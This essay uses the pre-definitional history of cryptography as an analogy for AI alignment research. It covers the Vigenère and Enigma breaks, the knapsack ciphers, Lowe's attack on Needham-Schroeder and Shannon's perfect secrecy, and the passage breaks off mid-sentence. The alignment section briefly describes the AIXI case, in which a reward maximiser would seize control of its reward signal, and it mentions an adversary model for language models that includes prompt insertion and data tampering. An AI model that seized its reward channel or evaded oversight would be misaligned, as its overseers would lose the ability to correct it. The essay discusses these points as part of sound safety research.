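# Cryptography before its security definitions, as a precedent for AI alignment

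## What a security definition is, and why alignment researchers look to cryptography

Cryptography is the study of methods for protecting information against people who try to read, alter or forge it. The methods include ciphers, which scramble a message so that only the holder of a secret key can read it, and digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message. People have used ciphers for more than two thousand years, but cryptographers had no mathematical definition of security for ciphers until the middle of the twentieth century, or for most of their other tasks until the 1980s or later. A designer proposed a scheme (a concrete method, such as a particular cipher), others attacked it, and users trusted it until somebody broke it. Designers then patched or replaced it, and the cycle repeated.

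Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have become interested in that history. They too have many proposed methods, many known failures and no agreed mathematical definition of success. Cryptographers were once in a similar position and escaped it at least partly by writing security definitions. Whether that precedent is useful for alignment depends first on what a security definition contains.

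### The parts of a definition

*On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* (Rogaway, 2004) explained security definitions to a general computer science audience. A security definition has to specify what the adversary (the attacker, modelled as an algorithm) may do and what counts as a successful attack. It also needs a syntax, which specifies the type of object under attack.

His first example is the pseudorandom generator. Cryptographic schemes use many random bits, so it helps to have a function that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that looks random. But "looks random" is hard to define.

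Syntactically, a generator is any function G: {0,1}ⁿ → {0,1}ᴺ with N > n ≥ 1, so it takes n bits and returns a longer string of N bits. The syntax doesn't require the output to look random, so a function that ignores its 100-bit input and returns 200 zeros is a generator. Rogaway wants it to qualify, because we have to say what an object is before we can say how good it is.

Quality comes from a game. The adversary is a distinguisher, an algorithm D with a button that it can press as often as it likes, and each press delivers a string of N bits. In game 1, every press picks a fresh random seed s and delivers G(s). In game 0, every press delivers N truly random bits. D does not know which game is running. When it is ready it outputs a single bit, 1 as a guess for game 1 or 0 as a guess for game 0, and stops. Its advantage is

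Adv(D) = Pr[D outputs 1 in game 1] − Pr[D outputs 1 in game 0].

The advantage measures how much better D does than guessing. A distinguisher that tosses a coin outputs 1 half the time in both games, so its advantage is 0. One that always outputs 1 also has an advantage of 0.

For the all-zeros generator, with its 200-bit output, D presses the button once and outputs 1 if it gets 200 zeros. In game 1 this always happens. In game 0 a random string is all zeros with probability 2⁻²⁰⁰, about 6 in 10⁶¹. The advantage is 1 − 2⁻²⁰⁰, which is almost the maximum of 1, so the generator is worthless.

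The same game also detects subtler failures. Suppose a generator outputs its 100-bit seed twice. Each half is perfectly random, and a count of zeros and ones would usually look normal, but a distinguisher that compares the two halves has an advantage of 1 − 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The generator fails the definition even if its designer never thought of that test, because the definition covers every distinguisher that anyone could write within the limits it sets, not just a list of known attacks.

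### Asymptotic and concrete security

With 100-bit seeds, a generator has at most 2¹⁰⁰ possible outputs, so a distinguisher with unlimited time could list them all and check whether its string appears. This attack works against every generator, so a cryptographer can ask at most that every reasonable distinguisher gets an insignificant advantage. There are two ways to handle the words "reasonable" and "insignificant".

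The asymptotic approach lets the seed length n grow. "Reasonable" means that the running time stays below some polynomial in n, and "insignificant" means negligible: for every constant c, the advantage is below 1/nᶜ for all sufficiently large n. Albrecht explains this threshold in *Definitions!*, a set of lecture slides that follows Rogaway's paper. Repeating an attack m times multiplies its chance of success by at most m, so if m is polynomial in n and the original chance is negligible, the new chance is negligible too. The approach gives a yes-or-no answer about security.

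The concrete approach bounds the advantage an adversary can get for a given amount of work, and the user decides whether that bound is small enough. In Albrecht's example, with a 128-bit seed, no distinguisher that runs for 2⁶⁴ steps has an advantage above 2⁻⁶⁴. For scale, he estimates that the 190 billion ARM processors made by 2020, each running at 2 GHz for a hundred years, would perform about 2¹⁰⁰ operations. The bound has to cover both work and advantage, because a scheme that takes 2¹²⁸ steps to break with certainty might still be open to a fast attack that works one time in three.

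Rogaway thinks the choice of whether to define security asymptotically shaped the field. The early definitions were all asymptotic. Practitioners found the language alien and the resulting schemes slow, and for years they and the theorists went to separate conferences. He and Mihir Bellare dropped the asymptotics when they wanted theory that engineers could use.

### Definitions that sound right

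Turning an informal goal into a definition is harder than the generator example suggests. Albrecht asks his students what it should mean for a block cipher to be secure. (A block cipher is a function that scrambles a fixed-size block of bits using a key; AES is the one in general use.) One natural proposal is that an attacker who sees the ciphertext, the scrambled output, should not learn the key. But a cipher that returns the message unchanged meets that requirement. A second proposal is that the attacker should not learn the message. A cipher that scrambles the first half of the message and leaves the second half readable meets this one, since the attacker never gets the whole message. Requiring that the attacker learn nothing about the message is too strict, because the ciphertext reveals at least the message's length.

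It seems that a ciphertext should reveal nothing about the message except its length. A block cipher can't meet this standard, because the same key and the same message always produce the same ciphertext. If Alice sends identical encrypted replies to a question about pizza and a question about committing crimes, an eavesdropper knows that her answers match.

The definition that cryptographers settled on is less intuitive than any of these. The adversary submits blocks of its choice and must tell whether the answers come from the cipher under a random key or from a random permutation, which never maps two blocks to the same block. Rogaway concedes that this gives the adversary more power than it would have in most real uses. He defends the definition as practical, because AES seems to meet it and designers can build simple, provably good schemes on top of it.

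Even experts get security definitions wrong at first. In 1995, Bellare and Rogaway published a definition for session-key distribution, which gives two parties a fresh shared key. Soon afterwards, Charles Rackoff produced an example showing that the definition was too weak for some of the applications that would use the key, because of one needless restriction on the order of the adversary's moves. Lipton (2010), in *Definitions, Definitions, Do We Need Them?*, describes this as normal in cryptography, where a definition sounds right, turns out to lack the property people wanted, and is replaced. He knows of two kinds of evidence that a definition is right. Very different formulations may prove equivalent, or the definition may have the consequences one would expect and no absurd ones. Neither proves that the mathematics has captured the informal idea.

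### What a reduction proves

Once there is a definition, cryptographers still have to show that a scheme meets it. They usually do this with a reduction, a proof that anyone who breaks the scheme could also solve a problem believed to be hard.

For example, a sender can use the generator to encrypt a message by picking a fresh secret seed s, then flipping each message bit where G(s) has a 1 and leaving it alone where G(s) has a 0. Suppose an adversary can name two messages, receive the encryption of one of them picked by coin toss, and guess which it was with probability ½ + δ. We can then build a distinguisher that takes a string from its button, uses it to encrypt one of the two messages picked by coin toss, runs the adversary on the result, and outputs 1 if the guess is right. In game 1, it outputs 1 with probability ½ + δ. In game 0, it outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, because the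 string is truly random and the ciphertext carries no information about the message. The distinguisher's advantage is therefore δ. So if no reasonable distinguisher gets a noticeable advantage against G, no reasonable adversary gets one against the encryption.

All of this holds only if G is good, and nobody has proved that a secure generator exists. Cryptographers call this approach (definition, scheme, reduction) provable security, a name that can mislead because the proof covers only what the model contains. Rogaway points out that standard models leave out the time real computation takes, the power it uses and the radiation it leaks. In *The Intersection of Encryption and AI*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2026) repeats his broader warning of ten years earlier that mathematics has no agency and cannot secure anything by itself. People have to write it into software, run it on hardware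 and operate it, and each step brings its own vulnerabilities.

### "Rather suddenly, in 1982"

According to Rogaway, security definitions emerged "rather suddenly, in 1982", when Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined what an encryption scheme should achieve and proved that a scheme of theirs achieved it. Before that, he writes, cryptography consisted of schemes and attacks, and the only reason to trust a scheme was that smart people had tried to break it and failed. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) describes the early days of modern cryptography similarly.

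We can call a field pre-definitional when it has schemes and attacks but no accepted security definition. A single primitive (a kind of cryptographic object, such as encryption or digital signatures) can also be pre-definitional while related primitives already have definitions.

The 1982 date needs some care, because Rogaway says in a footnote that his paragraph greatly simplifies the history. He lists earlier papers that set the context, including Claude Shannon's from 1949 and the 1976 paper in which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman introduced public-key cryptography. He also notes that Manuel Blum and Micali, and separately Andrew Yao, were working on the generator problem at nearly the same time. He gives Goldwasser and Micali a pivotal role but does not credit any one paper with the whole idea. He is also not a neutral source, since he had spent some fifteen years making definitions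 by the time he wrote, and he remarks elsewhere in the paper that definitions "emerge, change, and die more than people think". It is safest to treat 1982 as the year one central primitive got a definition people could build on, without assuming that the rest of cryptography had such definitions by then.

### The comparison with alignment

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Researchers disagree about the term's exact meaning, including whose intentions count and whether it makes sense to call a system aligned without saying how capable it is.

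Alignment researchers are drawn to cryptography partly by how cryptographers think. The essay *AI safety mindset* contrasts a bridge builder, who needs one design that stands up, with a cryptographer, who needs a design that withstands every attack an opponent could carry out. Cryptographers therefore presume that a new scheme is flawed until it has survived sustained attack. They have also learned to distrust arguments for security made only in words.

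The essay's example from AI is AIXI, a mathematical design by Marcus Hutter for a general intelligence that maximises a reward signal. Hutter imagined that its creators would control the signal and use it to train the system. His student Nick Hay pointed out that such a system would get more reward by seizing control of the signal. Because the design was fully formal, nobody could reply that Hutter had meant something else. The essay calls the analogy imperfect because an AI system that turns out as intended is not an adversary.

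Villa and colleagues go further and try to apply the same kind of definition to language models. They supply a syntax, with one algorithm that learns a model from data and another that answers prompts. They list the adversary's possible powers, such as tampering with training data, inserting text into prompts or inspecting the model. They then define a game in which whether the adversary wins depends on a predicate φ, a test that a result passes only if it is both helpful and harmless. They take φ as given, and acknowledge that for a general-purpose system neither correctness nor usefulness can be defined algorithmically. The winning condition therefore contains most of what people argue about in alignment, whereas in the generator game it was only whether a single bit was right.

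Wei Dai, a programmer known for the Crypto++ cryptography library, makes the most pointed use of the precedent in a comment addressed to Paul Christiano. Christiano had run OpenAI's language-model alignment team. When Filan (2021) interviewed him, he was at the Alignment Research Center, looking for ways to align future machine-learning systems with human interests.

Dai conceded that some ideas look unworkable to most people but succeed after a great deal of effort, such as public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate secretly without first sharing a key. He still thought Christiano was too optimistic. In most of computer science, he wrote, people can define their concepts fairly easily, prove theorems about them, and run algorithms to test and debug them. He expected the equivalents in alignment to be many times harder, so researchers might fail to become highly confident in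 a correct idea, or fail to tell exactly which of several similar ideas was right.

He cited cryptography as evidence that this work is slow even under better conditions. By his account, it took decades to refine "security" into notions such as indistinguishability under adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack, and then to find schemes that were secure. (Under that notion, the adversary cannot tell which of two messages a ciphertext hides, even if it can have other ciphertexts of its choice decrypted.) The earliest public-key algorithms that people deployed were all broken, though later algorithms grew out of them. If alignment ideas develop similarly but more slowly, he found it hard to see how things would turn out well. Ideas that are merely plausible, or close to the right one, could even be worse than none, because people might feel safer building and deploying more capable AI and put less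 into other ways of preventing the risk.

Some of these claims are better supported than others. "Decades" does not contradict "rather suddenly", since a first definition can arrive in one paper and take many more to refine. The claim about broken algorithms holds only if an algorithm counts as broken when its original design falls short of later security definitions. RSA, one of the first public-key schemes, relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, which is still hard for ordinary computers when the numbers are large enough. But RSA in its plainest form falls short of later definitions because it always turns the same message into the same ciphertext, so an eavesdropper can test a guess by encrypting it and comparing. Dai's last step, that near misses could do harm, is a prediction about how AI developers would behave, and the history of ciphers can support it only by analogy.

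The comparison leaves three possibilities open. Alignment may be where cryptography was before 1982, without definitions but on an ordinary path towards them. It may be at that stage but with much less time. Cryptographers could deploy schemes that failed and learn from each failure, whereas a failure by a sufficiently capable AI system might not allow a second attempt. Or the resemblance may be superficial, because cryptographers knew roughly that they wanted to stop outsiders from reading messages long before they could define that goal, and alignment researchers may not yet have a goal that clear.

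## How ciphers and protocols were judged before definitions

Before cryptography had security definitions, people could judge a cipher only by how well it had withstood cryptanalysts, the people who try to break ciphers. Diffie and Hellman observed in *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976) that cryptanalysts had eventually broken every system proposed before the twentieth century.

Each new cipher blocked the attacks that had defeated earlier ones, but then a cryptanalyst would find a regularity that its designer had overlooked. Cryptographers learned from each break one more property that a good cipher needs, but they could not tell how many more there were.

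### Letter counts and the Vigenère cipher

A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, in the same way throughout the message. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to do this, far too many to try. But the scholar al-Kindī, writing in Baghdad around 850, didn't need to try them. According to the course text *A History of Cryptography*, he saw that each letter's substitute appears as often as the original letter. In a long English message, for example, the most common ciphertext letter probably stands for E.

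The Vigenère cipher, which became popular in the sixteenth century, blocks this attack by changing the substitution from one letter to the next. Sender and receiver share a keyword, and each of its letters sets how many places to shift a letter of the message along the alphabet (A for 0, B for 1 and so on). With the keyword FIG, the shifts are 5, 8 and 6, repeated through the message. E becomes J, M or K depending on where it falls, so counting letters over the whole message reveals little. For about three centuries the cipher was known as *le chiffre indéchiffrable*, the indecipherable cipher.

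Its weakness is that the keyword repeats. Charles Babbage, the English computing pioneer, exploited this around 1854 but never published. Friedrich Kasiski, a retired Prussian officer, published a general method in 1863. To see how it works, suppose a cryptanalyst intercepts this message:

> BMSJM ZYPKL MTJZG QENJZ KYPKW QBJZS JMZXB NJAKF

The cryptanalyst looks for fragments of three or more letters that occur twice. SJMZ starts at the 3rd letter and again at the 30th, 27 places later. YPK starts at the 7th and again at the 22nd, 15 places later. The likeliest explanation is that the same piece of plaintext met the same part of the keyword both times, which can happen only if the distance is a multiple of the keyword's length. The only numbers that divide both 27 and 15 are 1 and 3. A keyword of one letter would shift the whole message by the same amount, and the cryptanalyst can rule that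 out by trying all 25 shifts. The keyword therefore probably has three letters. (Some repeats are coincidences, so with a longer message the cryptanalyst would collect many of them and look for the divisor that most of the distances share.)

Every third letter now has the same shift, so the message splits into three groups that al-Kindī's method can handle:

| Position in message | Ciphertext letters | Commonest | Shift if it stands for E | Key letter |
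|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 7, … | BJYLJQJYWJJXJF | J, 6 of 14 | 5 | F |
| 2, 5, 8, … | MMPMZEZPQZMBA | M, 4 of 13 | 8 | I |
| 3, 6, 9, … | SZKTGNKKBSZNK | K, 4 of 13 | 6 | G |

Undoing the shifts gives "We meet the general where the river meets the sea". SJMZ was MEET and YPK was THE. The last THE starts under a different key letter and is encrypted as BNJ, so not every repeated word produces a repeated fragment. Letter counts can be misleading in a message this short (M appears only one more time than Z in the middle group), so the cryptanalyst confirms the guess by checking that the result is English.

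### Enigma and breaks that nobody announces

Designers learned from Kasiski that the key must not repeat within a message. Rotor machines, developed in the early twentieth century, came close to guaranteeing this by passing each letter through wired wheels that turn with every keystroke. The German Enigma machine went through roughly 17,000 substitutions before it returned to its starting position, far more than the length of a message. It also had about 10²³ possible settings, and the German military trusted it throughout the Second World War. The number of settings was weak evidence of security, since a simple substitution cipher has several thousand times as many keys.

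The Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski broke Enigma in 1932, using the theory of permutations. He exploited a German procedure in which operators chose a three-letter setting for each message and enciphered it twice in a row, so the first and fourth letters of the ciphertext stood for the same letter. In 1939, weeks before the German invasion, Poland passed its methods to Britain and France.

At Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, Alan Turing and Gordon Welchman designed a machine that worked from guesses at part of a message, such as a routine weather report. Enigma's designers had added a reflector, which let the same setting both encipher and decipher, but as a side effect no letter could encipher to itself. So the codebreakers slid the guessed phrase along the ciphertext and rejected every position where a letter lined up with itself. For a phrase of 20 letters, this rules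 out about 54% of the wrong positions, since 1 − (25/26)²⁰ ≈ 0.54.

The Allies kept their break of Enigma from the public until the 1970s. During the war, German commanders knew of no break, so they had the same evidence as if Enigma had been secure. The cycle of break and fix depends on designers hearing about breaks, but the people best placed to find one often had the strongest reason to hide it.

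Secret knowledge could also help users. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977, contained substitution tables that its designers never fully explained. Years later, academic researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis, which tracks how differences between plaintexts affect the resulting ciphertexts, and found that the tables resisted it. IBM, which designed DES, and the US National Security Agency had already known of the attack. DES was stronger against this attack than outsiders had reason to expect, but for years they had judged ciphers without one of the best tools for breaking them.

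### Kerckhoffs's principle and public attack

Cryptography in this period did have some discipline. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught in Paris, argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures a complete description of it, so that only the key needs to be secret. A compromised key is easy to replace, but replacing a compromised design may mean replacing every machine in the field. Diffie and Hellman also assume that an opponent knows the design of a commercial system, because the opponent can study the equipment and because businesses need a common standard.

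Publishing a design also lets outsiders attack it. The US standards agency NIST relied on this when it replaced DES. From 1997 to 2000 it ran an open competition and published every candidate for cryptanalysts anywhere to study. The winner became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001. A cipher that survives this deserves more trust than one only its maker has seen, but it is hard to say how much more, or how many years of failed attacks would be enough to rely on it.

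By the 1970s cryptographers could also describe the attacker's powers fairly exactly. Diffie and Hellman list three grades of attack, in which the attacker has only ciphertext, has some plaintexts with their ciphertexts, or can get the encryptions of plaintexts it chooses. They regard a cipher that a ciphertext-only attack can break as totally insecure.

"New Directions in Cryptography" traces the most powerful of these attacks, the chosen-plaintext attack, to military radar after the Second World War, though the attack might look unrealistic. A radar station would send an approaching aircraft a challenge, and a friendly aircraft would encrypt it under the right key and send it back. When the aircraft flew over enemy territory, the enemy could also send challenges and study the replies.

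A security definition states what the adversary can do and what counts as a successful attack. Cryptographers in 1976 had a good account of the first but not of the second. Diffie and Hellman say that "any successful cryptanalytic operation" should cost too much to be worthwhile, but they don't say which operations count as successful.

### The knapsack ciphers

Public-key encryption went through the cycle quickly and in public. Ralph Merkle and Hellman published one of the first schemes in 1978. Odlyzko explains in *The Rise and Fall of Knapsack Cryptosystems* that the scheme was appealing because it could run more than 100 times as fast as RSA, its main rival.

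The scheme uses the knapsack problem, which is to find which weights in a list add up to a given total. The general problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for all cases would also solve a huge class of other problems for which nobody has found fast methods. But the problem is easy for some lists, such as 2, 3, 6, 13, 27, where each weight is larger than the sum of all the earlier ones. To make 21, we can work down from the largest weight: 27 is too big, 13 fits and leaves 8, 6 fits and leaves 2, 3 is too big, and 2 fits exactly.

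The receiver starts with an easy list and disguises it. In this small example, she multiplies each weight by 17 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 61, which gives 34, 51, 41, 38, 32. She publishes the new list. To send her the bits 10110, a sender adds the first, third and fourth weights and transmits 113. An eavesdropper has to work out which published weights add up to 113. The receiver multiplies 113 by 18, which undoes the multiplication by 17, and takes the remainder after dividing by 61. She gets 21 and uses her easy list to recover the bits. Real keys had about 100 weights of up to 200 bits each.

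Cryptographers had evidence both for and against the security of the Merkle-Hellman cipher. Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, and Richard Zippel broke a simplified version in *On the Security of the Merkle-Hellman Cryptographic Scheme*. They thought the full version seemed to resist their attack, and they suggested ways to strengthen it. In *The Cryptographic Security of Compact Knapsacks (Preliminary Report)*, Shamir even argued that, under certain assumptions, finding the hidden structure was as hard as solving general knapsack problems. But a result Gilles Brassard proved in 1979 implied that breaking such a cipher was probably easier than solving the general problem. Odlyzko describes experts as highly suspicious from the start, though suspicion alone did not show how to break the cipher.

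In April 1982 Shamir announced that he could break the basic Merkle-Hellman knapsack scheme in polynomial time. *A Preliminary Report on the Cryptanalysis of Merkle-Hellman Knapsack Cryptosystems* (Brickell, Davis and Simmons, 1983) reports that the announcement "caused a furor". *A Polynomial Time Algorithm for Breaking the Basic Merkle-Hellman Cryptosystem* (Shamir, 1983) describes the scheme's security as a major open problem since 1976.

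His attack goes after the disguise. In the example, the receiver recovers her smallest weight as 34 × 18 − 10 × 61 = 2. Dividing by 34 × 61 gives

18/61 − 10/34 = 2/(34 × 61),

which is tiny because 2 is small. The other small weights give similar equations, so the fractions 10/34, 15/51 and 12/41 (about 0.294, 0.294 and 0.293) all lie close to 18/61 (about 0.295). The attacker knows the denominators, since they are the public weights, and has to find numerators that bring the fractions together.

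With 200-bit numbers, such close agreement is so rare that usually only the right numerators produce it. Shamir noticed that an algorithm by Hendrik Lenstra would find those numerators in polynomial time. The attacker can then turn the public list back into an easy one using any multiplier and modulus whose ratio is close enough, even if they aren't the ones the receiver chose.

Lenstra's *Integer Programming and Cryptography* corrected a *Scientific American* report that Shamir had solved the knapsack problem itself. Shamir had shown only that one disguise was too weak, so a designer could reasonably try a stronger one, and several did. The obvious change was to repeat the multiplication with different numbers, but Ernest Brickell broke that version too. Odlyzko's *Cryptanalytic Attacks on the Multiplicative Knapsack Cryptosystem* (1984) gave attacks on simple variants of another Merkle-Hellman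 scheme, supported by heuristic arguments rather than full proofs. Brickell, and separately Jeffrey Lagarias and Odlyzko, then found ways to solve many knapsack problems with large weights without looking for a disguise.

Benny Chor and Ronald Rivest responded with a scheme whose weights were small enough to "foil" those last attacks. In *A Knapsack Type Public Key Cryptosystem*, they reported that they knew of no attack that could break it in a reasonable time. Users of the Merkle-Hellman scheme had started with much the same assurance. Serge Vaudenay broke the Chor-Rivest scheme at its recommended sizes in 1998.

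RSA came from the same few years and has lasted much better, which would have been hard to predict in 1978. The knapsack scheme seemed to rest on a harder problem, since the general knapsack problem is NP-complete and nobody has shown that factoring is. But the scheme's security depended on the difficulty of the particular knapsacks that the receiver's procedure produced, and no theorem showed that those were hard.

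### A protocol that stood for seventeen years

An attacker can defeat a protocol without breaking any encryption. In *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers* (1978), Needham and Schroeder designed protocols that let two parties on a network confirm each other's identity. They assumed an intruder who could alter, copy, replay or forge any message. They warned that such protocols are "prone to extremely subtle errors" that normal use would probably not reveal, and asked for better ways to verify them.

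They were right. In 1981 Dorothy Denning and Giovanni Sacco pointed out a flaw in the version that uses shared secret keys. An intruder who obtained an old conversation key, and had copied the message that delivered it, could impersonate one of the parties indefinitely. *Authentication Revisited* discussed a repair.

The public-key version had a different flaw, which took until 1995 to find. Write Bob{x, Alice} for a message containing x and Alice's name, encrypted with Bob's public key so that only Bob can read it. Once both parties have each other's public keys, three messages remain:

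1. Alice picks a random number x and sends Bob{x, Alice}.
2. Bob picks a random number y and sends back Alice{x, y}.
3. Alice sends back Bob{y}.

The argument for the protocol is that only Bob could have read x, so when x comes back, Alice knows she has reached Bob. By the same argument, Bob knows he has reached Alice when y comes back, because only Alice could have read y.

Lowe (1995) found the gap in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*. He made explicit the assumption that the intruder may also be an ordinary user of the network, with whom others sometimes choose to talk. The attack starts when Alice opens a normal session with the intruder, Ivan.

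1. Alice sends Ivan the message Ivan{x, Alice}.
2. Ivan decrypts it, re-encrypts the contents for Bob, and sends Bob{x, Alice} while posing as Alice.
3. Bob answers with Alice{x, y}. Ivan intercepts the message but can't read it.
4. Ivan forwards Alice{x, y} unchanged to Alice, as if it were his own reply. It has the form she expects, and it contains her x.
5. Alice decrypts it and returns y to the person she thinks chose it, by sending Ivan{y}.
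6. Ivan now knows y and sends Bob{y}. Bob concludes that he is talking to Alice.

Some designers had suggested using x and y afterwards as shared secrets to authenticate further messages. Ivan knows both, so Lowe points out that if Bob is a bank, Ivan can send an order in Alice's name to transfer £1,000 to himself.

The repair is to put Bob's name in his reply, making it Alice{Bob, x, y}. When Ivan forwards this, Alice sees Bob's name where she expects Ivan's and stops. Needham and Schroeder had taken the same precaution in their paper's shared-key protocol. They explained that the server's reply must name the intended recipient, or an intruder could redirect the conversation. In 1994 Needham and Martín Abadi made it a general rule of prudent design that a message should name any party whose identity matters to its meaning. Break and fix did produce rules of thumb like this one, but they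 protected a message only if the designer remembered to apply them to it.

Lowe at first only conjectured that the repaired protocol was safe. In *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, he tested it with a model checker, a program that explores every sequence of events in a small model. To use it, he had to write down exactly what the protocol should achieve. Bob may accept a session with Alice only if Alice has taken part in a run with Bob, and vice versa. The original protocol gives this assurance to Alice but not to Bob. The program found no attack on the repaired protocol in a system with one initiator and one responder, each taking part in a single run. Lowe then proved by hand that any attack on a larger system would imply an attack on this small one.

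This was stronger support than seventeen years of use had given the original, although it assumes that the encryption is perfect. Lowe notes that an earlier published proof of the original protocol had been incorrect, so a proof alone did not guarantee security. How he stated the goal also mattered. The attack would satisfy a looser requirement that Alice be present, since she is online and answering messages. It counts as a failure under Lowe's requirement because she never tried to talk to Bob.

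### What the informal goal left open

Long before anyone had defined security, practitioners could say that the enemy must not read the message. Diffie and Hellman wrote, slightly more carefully, that a privacy system stops unauthorised people from extracting information from messages on a public channel. This standard was clear enough to show that Vigenère and Enigma had failed, but not to settle several other cases.

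An enemy may be able to alter a message without reading it. Diffie and Hellman give the example of changing "erase file 7" into "erase file 8". Suppose the sender encrypts by flipping message bits according to a secret random string. The standard character codes for 7 and 8 differ in their last four bits, so an attacker who knows where the digit is can flip those bits in the ciphertext, and the receiver will erase the wrong file. Diffie and Hellman suggested encrypting the date and time with the message, using a cipher in which any small change to the ciphertext garbles the decrypted message. They also noted that a system built for privacy will not generally stop an enemy from repeating old messages or combining parts of them.

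The informal goal also refers to only one message and leaves open how many messages a key may protect. If the sender uses the same secret string twice, an eavesdropper can combine the two ciphertexts so that the string cancels out. The result shows exactly where the two messages differ, and the eavesdropper can check guesses about one message against the other. American codebreakers in the VENONA project read Soviet traffic because the Soviets had reused key material in this way, even though the cipher they used, the one-time pad, is unbreakable when each key is used once.

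Partial information was harder to judge. In the knapsack example the public weights are 34, 51, 41, 38 and 32, and only 51 and 41 are odd. The ciphertext 113 is also odd, so an eavesdropper knows that exactly one of the second and third message bits is a 1. Every Merkle-Hellman ciphertext leaked a bit of information like this. Odlyzko says that cryptographers found the leak suspicious, since an ideal system should reveal nothing, but that nobody found a way to exploit it. Yet a one-bit leak was fatal to a protocol for playing poker at a distance, where one bit about a card can be worth money. Cryptographers who judged a scheme by whether anyone had recovered its messages had no agreed way to decide whether one leaked bit counted as a break.

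## Shannon's perfect secrecy, a correct definition few could use

In the late 1970s, cryptographers wondered whether one leaked bit should count against the knapsack cipher. *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), by the mathematician Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories, already contained a definition that answered the question. A cipher has perfect secrecy if an observer can learn nothing about the message from the ciphertext, even with unlimited computing power. A cipher that leaks one bit fails this test, but so do RSA and every cipher that protects long messages with a short key. Shannon's definition was correct, but it couldn't help anyone choose between the ciphers people wanted to use.

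The article grew out of a classified report, *A Mathematical Theory of Cryptography*, dated September 1, 1945 on its cover sheet and in a footnote in the original printing of the 1949 article. Some sources wrongly date the report to 1946, the year given in a retyped copy of the article, apparently by mistake. Diffie (2015), in *Preface to Claude Shannon's A Mathematical Theory of Cryptography*, worked from two typescripts of the report and found the same dates on both. He also points out that Shannon developed much of information theory in this report, to support the cryptography, three years before publishing it as a theory of communication.

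### Before and after the ciphertext

Shannon describes what an eavesdropper knows as a set of probabilities. Some messages are more likely than others before the eavesdropper intercepts anything, and the ciphertext may change those probabilities.

As an example, Shannon opened a book at random, put his pencil down on the words "creases to", and worked out what an eavesdropper would learn if that text were encrypted with a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by the same amount. There are only 26 keys, so the eavesdropper can list every possible decryption. After three letters, four decryptions were still fairly likely. After four letters, there were two, and the wrong one, PERN, was more likely at 63% than the correct one, CREA, at 37%. After five letters, only CREAS was left.

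With perfect secrecy, the probabilities never move. Write M for the message and C for the ciphertext. The condition is that for every message m and every ciphertext c that can occur,

P(M = m | C = c) = P(M = m).

The left side is the probability of m for someone who has seen c, and the right side is its probability before c is seen. The two must be equal whatever those initial probabilities are.

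Shannon argues that this is what we mean by secrecy. If no probability changes, the ciphertext can't affect anything the enemy decides to do. If some probability can change, then in some situations the enemy might act differently, and the cipher has given something away. He considers the objection that the enemy at least learns that somebody sent a message. His answer is to include a blank among the possible messages and encrypt it whenever there is nothing to say. (Length is a similar problem, which users can avoid by padding every message to the same length.)

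### The one-time pad

Shannon's smallest example has two messages, "yes" and "no", and two keys. Key A turns "yes" into 0 and "no" into 1, and key B does the reverse. The sender and receiver choose the key in advance by tossing a fair coin.

Suppose an eavesdropper thinks there is a 90% chance that the answer is yes, and then intercepts a 0. Either the answer was yes and the key was A, which has probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, or the answer was no and the key was B, which has probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The chance of yes is now 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9, the same as before. If p is the initial probability of yes, the calculation becomes

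½p / (½p + ½(1 − p)) = p,

and intercepting a 1 gives the same result. The coin has to be fair. If key A came up 60% of the time, a 0 would raise the probability of yes from 90% to about 93%.

The one-time pad does this separately for every bit of a longer message. The key, or pad, is a random string k of n bits, and the ciphertext is c = m ⊕ k. The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. For any message m and any ciphertext c, exactly one pad turns the first into the second, namely m ⊕ c, and the sender will have picked that pad with probability 2⁻ⁿ. So every message produces c with the same probability, 2⁻ⁿ, and the overall probability of c is also 2⁻ⁿ. By Bayes' theorem,

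P(M = m | C = c) = P(M = m) × P(C = c | M = m) / P(C = c) = P(M = m) × 2⁻ⁿ / 2⁻ⁿ = P(M = m).

Trying every pad doesn't help an attacker, because the ciphertext then decrypts to every possible message of that length. One pad gives MONDAY, another gives FRIDAY, and the attacker can't tell from the ciphertext which is right. The engineer Gilbert Vernam had described this kind of cipher in 1926, but Shannon's definition made it possible to prove how secure it was.

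The proof covers secrecy only. It doesn't stop an attacker from altering the message, as in the "erase file 7" example.

### Why the key has to be so long

Shannon also proved that perfect secrecy requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages. Under perfect secrecy, an eavesdropper who sees a ciphertext c learns nothing that changes the probability of any message, so for each possible message there must be at least one key that encrypts it to c. These keys must all be different, because if one key encrypted two messages to c, the receiver could not tell which one was sent.

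A message of 1,000 bits has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible values. With a 128-bit key, at most 2¹²⁸ of them could have produced a given ciphertext, so an attacker with unlimited time can rule out all but a tiny fraction. Public-key ciphers lack perfect secrecy even for short messages, because anyone with the public key and unlimited time can encrypt every possible message in every possible way and see which one matches the ciphertext.

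Two offices that want to exchange a terabyte of files with perfect secrecy need a terabyte of random pad. They must deliver the pad by a route the enemy can't read, and they can use it only once. They could have sent the files by that route instead, so the pad is useful only if they can deliver it before they know what they will want to send. Shannon estimated that about half of ordinary English is redundant, so compressing English text first would roughly halve the pad. He thought perfect secrecy was suitable for correspondence between the highest levels of command, or where there are very few possible messages.

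### What happened when the Soviets reused their pads

The key-length theorem also shows why a pad works only once. Two yes-or-no answers make four possible pairs of messages, but if the sender encrypts both with the same key, there are still only two keys. An eavesdropper who sees the same bit twice knows that the two answers agree. In general,

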